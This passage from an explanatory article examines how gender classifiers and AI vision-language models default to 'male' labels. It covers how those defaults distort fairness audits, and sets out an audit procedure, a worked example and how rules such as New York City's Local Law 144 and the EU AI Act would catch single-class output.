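| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

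Women make up 58% of the workforce on average across the 15 occupations, but the models labeled only 12% to 24% of the pictures "female". The table records only occupations and guesses, so the workforce shares are a comparison, not correct answers. The guesses also match the workforce shares only loosely, and both Qwen models labeled more pilots than hairdressers female.

The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually male, and described 80% of the delivery drivers as men. It described 27% of the hairdressers as women and 8% as men, but when it had to guess, it answered "male" for 97% of the same pictures. An auditor could therefore get nearly all "male" labels or almost no labels from the same pictures.

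### Female associations that disappear before the answer

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations inside the models. These models represent each patch of an image as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The researchers compared these vectors with those for 21 female words, such as "mother", and 21 male words, such as "father". If most of the words closest to a patch were female, the patch got a female score. Each image's score was the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest associations.

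For firefighters and construction workers, the male association persisted or grew through the layers. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a female association appeared in the middle layers, then fell sharply near the output and sometimes became male. Nurses and makeup artists had stronger female associations, which weakened but remained. When the researchers randomly reassigned the words' genders, the signal shrank by 98%, so the signal depended on the words' meaning.

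Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to have worsened the loss of the female association without causing it. A version of Qwen2-VL without this tuning lost the association in the same way but less severely. The loss also seems specific to images. When the researchers gave the tuned model the name of an occupation without a picture, the female association for nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger towards the output.

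To test whether these associations affect the answers, the researchers removed a "gender direction" from the image vectors in a middle layer of Qwen2-VL. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and 50% to 40% for librarians. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the change for librarians was only two pictures. The share for firefighters stayed at 0%, which is little evidence either way because it could not have fallen.

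Adding a female direction gave stronger evidence. On 30 pictures for each of three occupations that the models usually called male, it raised Qwen2-VL's "female" answers from about 22% to 100% and LLaVA's to about 97%. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The two experiments are good evidence that associations in the middle layers influence the answer, but they don't identify which later components suppress the female associations.

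The researchers doubt that the frequency of men in the training data fully explains the male default, because the models also default to "male" for occupations whose training material is probably not mostly male. A classifier that relied on each occupation's base rate would label an obscured hairdresser female. When Qwen2-VL was prompted to explain its reasoning about a florist, its output included the statement that flower shops are typically associated with women, but it still answered "male". The researchers compare the male default to the human habit of assuming that a person of unspecified gender is a man.

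Data frequency could still be a large part of the explanation. The study did not count men and women in the models' training data, where obscured or faceless workers might be mostly male even in occupations dominated by women. The test pictures were also synthetic. The researchers found similar results with real photographs, but only for construction workers and nurses. Neither is among the occupations that are associated with women but for which the models output "male".

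Labels like these undercount women and also skew the female group toward certain occupations. Nurses, preschool teachers and makeup artists made up only a fifth of the pictures but about 60% of the figures Qwen2-VL labeled female. An audit that compared pay using such labels would partly measure differences between occupations, and the formula for the diluted gap would not apply.

### Labels from names

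Names usually contain more information about gender than photos of people in helmets. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, used genderComputer, which infers gender from a person's name and country. The tool assigned a gender to 622,995 of the roughly one million users who had answered questions on the programming site and given both their name and country. It labelled about 11% of those 622,995 users as women.

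The researchers compared the tool with crowd workers' judgements of 396 names. Precision was 93% for men and 79% for women, but recall for women was only 59%. By the dilution formula, a measured gap would be about 72% of the true one. They then rechecked names on which the workers and the tool disagreed about women, and sided with the tool in nine cases, which raised recall for women to 83%. Rechecking only disagreements cannot lower the tool's overall accuracy, so the corrected results probably overstate it somewhat.

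The crowd workers also defaulted to male. Of 17 names that the tool could not classify, they labelled 14 male and three female. Their judgements would therefore be biased as a reference for stated gender, but Amendola and colleagues wanted to know how users perceive one another. For that purpose, a woman who uses a male-sounding name to avoid prejudice should be labelled male, although the same label would be an error in an audit of how a company treats women.

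A name tool can also perform much worse on the people who need labels than on the people it was tested on. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) inferred the missing genders using about 600,000 pairs of first names and self-reported genders. In testing, the method labelled 94.5% of people, with an F1 score of 99.25 out of 100 for those it labelled.

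In the actual database, 41.1% of CVs had a self-reported gender. The method labelled another 36.2%, which was only about 62% of those without a stated gender, and 22.6% remained unknown. The test used people who had stated their gender, and those who hadn't may more often have left their names blank or had names missing from the data.

Kaya and Bogers repeated their analysis using only self-reported gender and found the same trends. In the main analysis, for example, women's selection rate was about 81% of men's among candidates whom recruiters found without AI recommendations and contacted. This is good evidence that labelling errors did not produce the results, though the repeat covers only people who registered before the portal stopped collecting gender.

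### "Unknown" and the people it leaves out

Letting a tool answer "unknown" reduces forced guesses, but it can make the estimated share of women much less certain. In *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations*, Tubella Salinas, González and Martínez-Fernández (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the names and, where available, locations of 14,988 members of organisations on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model labelled 58.0% male, 12.1% female and 29.9% unknown.

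Women are 12.1% of everyone but 17.2% of the people with a label. The second figure estimates the true share only if women are equally common among the people without a label. Even if every label is correct, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 42%. Some labels are also wrong. In a pilot with 360 users, Gemini agreed only moderately with labels that the researchers had assigned by hand using photographs and social media. The researchers concluded that the method can't reliably replace human judgement.

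A tool that leaves a larger share of women than men unlabelled can make women seem rarer without mislabelling anyone. If it correctly labels 90% of the men in the running example and 45% of the women, the labelled group contains 810 men and 45 women. Women then appear to be 5.3% of the population instead of 10%. If it answered "unknown" for every woman, the "woman" column would be empty again.

Dropping people whose gender is unknown from a fairness audit carries a similar risk, because the employer may treat them differently from people with labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that when some labels are missing, an auditor cannot tell who was harmed or whether an attempted remedy reduced the disparity.

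The "unknown" label groups some non-binary people with men and women whose names are ambiguous or missing, while other non-binary people are still labeled "male" or "female". The non-binary count is always zero because the model has no label for it. Tubella Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that inferred labels may not capture non-binary contributors.

Models may also decline to answer more often about some genders than others. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 16 language models how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person as having each of 316 physical attributes. The models abstained disproportionately when asked about a non-binary person. This happened mostly in Gemini 3 Flash and instruction-tuned open models, and rarely in the versions without instruction tuning.

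The models rated descriptions rather than labelling people, so the result may not carry over directly to gender classifiers. Declining can be a sensible response to a question that assumes non-binary people look a certain way. But some models refused by choosing 1, the lowest rating on the scale. A program that recorded only the number would treat those refusals as judgements that non-binary people are very unlikely to have the attribute.

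## What a fairness audit should check and report

Most checks that catch a one-gender classifier need only a table of counts. They also work when the model predicts something else, such as who should get a job, and the audit compares its predictions by gender.

### The procedure

1. Before seeing any results, set the recall the model must reach and the smallest number of people to test in each class and group. Otherwise an auditor could dismiss a bad result because the group was small, or keep adding people until one of them gets the missing label.
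2. Count the actual and predicted labels before calculating any rate. The counts reveal an empty column immediately, as well as a gender that vanished while someone was preparing the data.
3. Make a full table of counts for each group and each intersection of groups, such as women over 40. A column can be empty for one group even if the overall table looks normal.
4. Within each group, compare the model's accuracy with that of always predicting the majority class. A model can owe a high accuracy entirely to the class proportions.
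5. Report recall for every class with a 95% interval. This catches models that use the rarer label a few times but miss nearly everyone it applies to.
6. Give results for both realistic and equal class proportions. Accuracy tends to look too good on the first, and precision for the rarer class on the second.
7. Examine the scores as well as the labels, to find out whether a different threshold would help.
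8. Treat an undefined measure as a failed check, never as zero. For a difference between groups, zero means perfect parity.
9. Repeat the checks after deployment. When the mix of people changes, a classifier that used both labels in testing may stop using one of them.

### How many people to test

By the upper bound given earlier, a classifier that misses all 29 women in a test has a recall for women below 10%, but estimating recall precisely takes more women. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n), where r is recall and n is the number of women tested. It is widest when r is 50%, which the next table assumes.

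| Margin of error | Women needed | Random sample needed if 10% are women | If 3% are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 43 | 430 | 1,400 |
| ±10 points | 97 | 970 | 3,200 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 3,850 | 12,800 |

An auditor who can choose people by gender avoids most of the burden shown in the last two columns. For a hiring model, the precision of an equal opportunity estimate depends on the number of qualified women. The earlier example of 1,000 applicants had only five, which is too few for a precise estimate with any statistical method.

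### A worked audit

Suppose a recruitment agency wants to compare how often it shortlists men and women, but has no record of most applicants' gender. A vendor offers a tool that infers gender from application letters, which it advertises as 91% accurate. Before testing the tool, an auditor decides that recall must be at least 70% for each gender in each age group, and that the test must include at least 97 women, with at least 29 of them in each age group. The auditor then tests the tool on 1,000 past applicants who stated their gender, 900 men and 100 women.

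The tool labels 970 people "man" and 30 "woman", so neither column of the overall table is empty. Splitting the table by age shows a different pattern.

| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 492 | 8 | 500 |
| Women under 40 | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Column total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

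The tool labelled everyone aged 40 and over "man". The vendor's figure is still correct, because 914 of the 1,000 labels are right. A baseline that always predicts "man" would get 900 right. Among people under 40, the tool's accuracy is 90.2%, compared with 87.7% for the baseline. Among people aged 40 and over, both score 93.0%, so the tool is more accurate in the age group where it identifies no women.

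Recall is 99.1% for men (interval 98.3% to 99.5%), 31% for women under 40 (22% to 43%), and 0% for older women (upper bound about 10%). Both upper limits for women are well below 70%, so the tool fails for women in both age groups.

The same recalls give very different results in a population with equal numbers of men and women, assuming that only the proportions change:

| | 900 men, 100 women | 500 men, 500 women |
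|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 61% |
| Precision, "woman" | 73% | 96% |

An auditor who reported only the accuracy from the first column and the precision from the second would make the tool look excellent.

An auditor can use the scores to check whether the tool distinguishes older women from older men at all. Suppose the AUC for older applicants is 0.74. With 30 women and 400 men, the AUC of uninformative scores would have a standard error of 0.055, so 0.74 is more than four standard errors above chance. The threshold is therefore part of the problem. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the two averages would correctly identify about 20 of the 30 older women but mislabel about 130 of the 400 older men. Recall would be about 68% for both groups, slightly below the required 70%.

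Among the older applicants, precision for "woman" and the shortlisting rate of people with that label are both 0/0, so the agency can't use the tool to compare older men and women. The auditor reports both values as undefined, publishes the table and rejects the tool. If the vendor lowers the threshold, it has to choose the new threshold using separate data, and the auditor has to repeat the test on other people.

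Suppose the agency had skipped the audit and used the tool on 5,000 new applicants, and the tool had labelled 60 of them (1.2%) "woman", compared with 3.0% in the test. Correcting for the overall error rates would suggest that women had fallen from 10% of applicants to about 1.5%. But the share labelled "woman" would also drop to 1.2% if the proportion of applicants under 40 had fallen from 57% to 23%, and women would then still make up about 8% of applicants. To distinguish between these explanations, the agency could check the applicants' ages or ask a new sample to state their gender.

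### Stopping training on class-averaged accuracy

Developers can also use recall for each class to decide when to stop training. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, trained classifiers to predict the gender of the person a text is about, addressed to, or written by. More than 80% of their Wikipedia examples, roughly 10 million out of 12 million, were labelled "masculine", and the rest were split evenly between "feminine" and "neutral". They oversampled the smaller classes and used the average accuracy over the three classes to decide when to stop.

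A classifier that labelled every Wikipedia text "masculine" would have an overall accuracy of about 83%, but its average accuracy across the three classes would be 33%. The classifier trained only on Wikipedia recognised 88.7% of masculine, 88.2% of feminine and 68.6% of neutral texts, an average of 82%. If the test data had the same class proportions as the training data, its overall accuracy would be about 87%. It therefore beats the constant classifier by only about four points on overall accuracy but nearly 50 on the class average.

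Monitoring balanced accuracy doesn't protect a network during the early stage when it labels everyone "man". In the two-setting model described earlier, balanced accuracy stays at 50% for as long as accuracy stays at 90%, so a rule that waits for either to improve could stop training too soon. Oversampling does help at this stage, because that model labels everyone correctly after one step if men and women have equal total weight. Balanced accuracy matters more later, when a network begins to recognise women but makes some extra mistakes on men.

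Even with these precautions, one of the classifiers was almost constant. Dinan and colleagues tested it on a new set of texts with nearly equal numbers of each gender. It had learned to predict the gender of the person a text addresses, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| What the classifier had to predict | Masculine texts recognised | Feminine texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of the person addressed | 392 of 411 | 13 of 382 |
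| Gender of the person discussed | 383 of 384 | 2 of 401 |
| Gender of the writer or speaker | 396 of 396 | 3 of 371 |

The researchers attribute these specialised classifiers' poor results to the difficulty of transferring to other questions. That can't explain the result in the first row, which is for the task this classifier was trained on. Class imbalance is also an unconvincing explanation, because only about 63% of the training examples with a known gender were masculine, even before oversampling. But the addressee's gender was unknown in about two thirds of the examples, and the researchers gave these random labels that changed during training. The signal from the remaining examples may have been too weak.

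The class average on the new texts was about 50% in every row, which shows the failure. A developer who relied on the stopping rule without running a separate test could have missed it.

Dinan and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on all three questions, using both the original test sets and the new one. For the gender of the person discussed, its recall was about 87% for both genders on Wikipedia, but 64% for men and 61% for women on the new texts. Different class proportions can't explain this drop. The new texts were conversational, and people wrote them specially for the test. To isolate the effect of class proportions, an auditor should draw the balanced and realistic test sets from the same source.

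### What current rules would catch

Few rules mention single-class output, but some require figures that would reveal it. The next table shows those figures for three constant models, using the running example in which 5% of applicants are qualified.

| | Gender classifier: everyone is "man" | Hiring model: reject everyone | Hiring model: accept everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring rule | no women in the published counts, if the audit uses its labels | selection rates of 0%, ratio undefined | selection rates of 100%, ratio of 1 |
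| EU AI Act, accuracy by group | 100% for men, 0% for women | 95% for both | 5% for both |

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. They then divide each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. The employer must publish the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown.

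The rule doesn't set a minimum ratio or require auditors to check who was qualified. It also gives no instructions for a tool that selects nobody. A reader of the published table would probably notice selection rates of 0%, but someone who looked only at the ratios could easily approve a tool that accepts everyone.

For tools that produce scores, the rule compares how many people in each group score above the median of all applicants. This can catch bias that a high threshold hides. The earlier hiring model, for example, gives men scores of about 0.3 and women about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects everyone. If the men's scores vary slightly, everyone above the median is a man and the women's impact ratio is 0. But if every man scores exactly 0.3, the median is also 0.3, so nobody scores above it and the ratio is undefined.

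The rule lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still report its size and rate. A percentage is a poor criterion. In an audit of 100,000 people, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. Yet one of the rule's examples has 168 applicants and includes ratios for groups of four, each 2.4% of the total. In another example, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women are selected, and selecting one more would raise their impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

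That second example also shows why auditors should check that their tables add up. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, while its intersectional table lists 395, with 172 selected. Thirteen extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections, so at least one of the tables is wrong. The first table gives an impact ratio of 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, but the counts in the second give 0.84.

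New York's State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will become more aggressive in general.

The federal rules that the city drew on are also changing. The city takes its sex and race categories from a form that large employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and the EEOC (2026) has proposed abolishing it. The city's calculations follow the commission's guidelines on unequal hiring outcomes, which the Justice Department has concluded are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The city's rule states its own formulas, so the calculations don't depend on the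 guidelines, but the city may have to redefine the categories.

The EU AI Act sets broader requirements for data, accuracy and documentation in systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system will be used. Developers must also look for likely biases and gaps in the data. A careful developer who follows these rules should notice a test set with only five women, but the article doesn't set a minimum number, and representative data can be 90% male if the population is.

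The European Commission's *Article 15* requires that accuracy be "appropriate" and that the instructions for use state the metrics. It doesn't name a metric or require a comparison with a baseline. *Annex IV* is more useful because it requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for specific groups and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system.

Accuracy figures for each group would expose a gender classifier that labels everyone "man", because accuracy among women is the same as recall for women. They would not expose a hiring model that rejects everyone unless someone questioned the use of accuracy as the metric. A company that buys the system may not see these figures, since the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to include them only "when appropriate".

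Annex IV also requires a plan for evaluating the system after its release. The accuracy requirements don't apply yet because amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and August 2, 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

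The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends reporting accuracy with details of a realistic test set and suggests that developers may break the results down by segment. A breakdown by gender would expose a classifier that always predicts "man", but the framework leaves that choice to the developer.

### Cost, privacy and small groups

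The main expense in an audit is finding people who have stated their gender, while counting predicted labels costs almost nothing. An auditor can save money by testing people in stages. A classifier with 70% recall for women would miss all of the first five women only about once in 400 tests. An auditor who sets the rule in advance can therefore reject a classifier after five misses and run the larger test only on classifiers that recognise some women.

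Privacy is a harder problem, because an audit for bias against women has to record which people are women. Under EU law, gender isn't one of the special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, though ordinary data protection rules still apply. An audit that compares women by ethnicity does need special-category data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also protect the data, delete it afterwards and keep it from other parties.

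The European Commission proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that legislators restored the stricter test of "strict necessity". The EU's data protection bodies had asked for this in January, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies allowing the processing at all on the grounds that detecting bias protects people from discrimination and is therefore a substantial public interest.

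The ban on sharing could make it hard to give an outside auditor individual records. The company could instead run the auditor's program on its own computers and hand over only the counts. The auditor would then need another way to check that the company used the right data, such as inspecting the process on site.

Counts can still identify people. If only two women over 60 applied for a job and a published table shows that the model rejected both, anyone who knows they applied learns the result. The auditor can keep the full table and publish one with merged groups, but merging can hide the failure the audit found. In the worked audit, combining the two age groups would show 30 "woman" labels and conceal that no one aged 40 or over received one. The auditor should therefore state in the published version that one group never received one of the labels, even if the exact counts are withheld.

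Very small groups may never reach the minimum number. An auditor can combine data from several years, or from several employers that use the same tool, provided the tool hasn't changed. If there are still too few people, the report should give the number tested and describe the result as inconclusive rather than give a ratio, because a ratio based on four people could change substantially with the next applicant.
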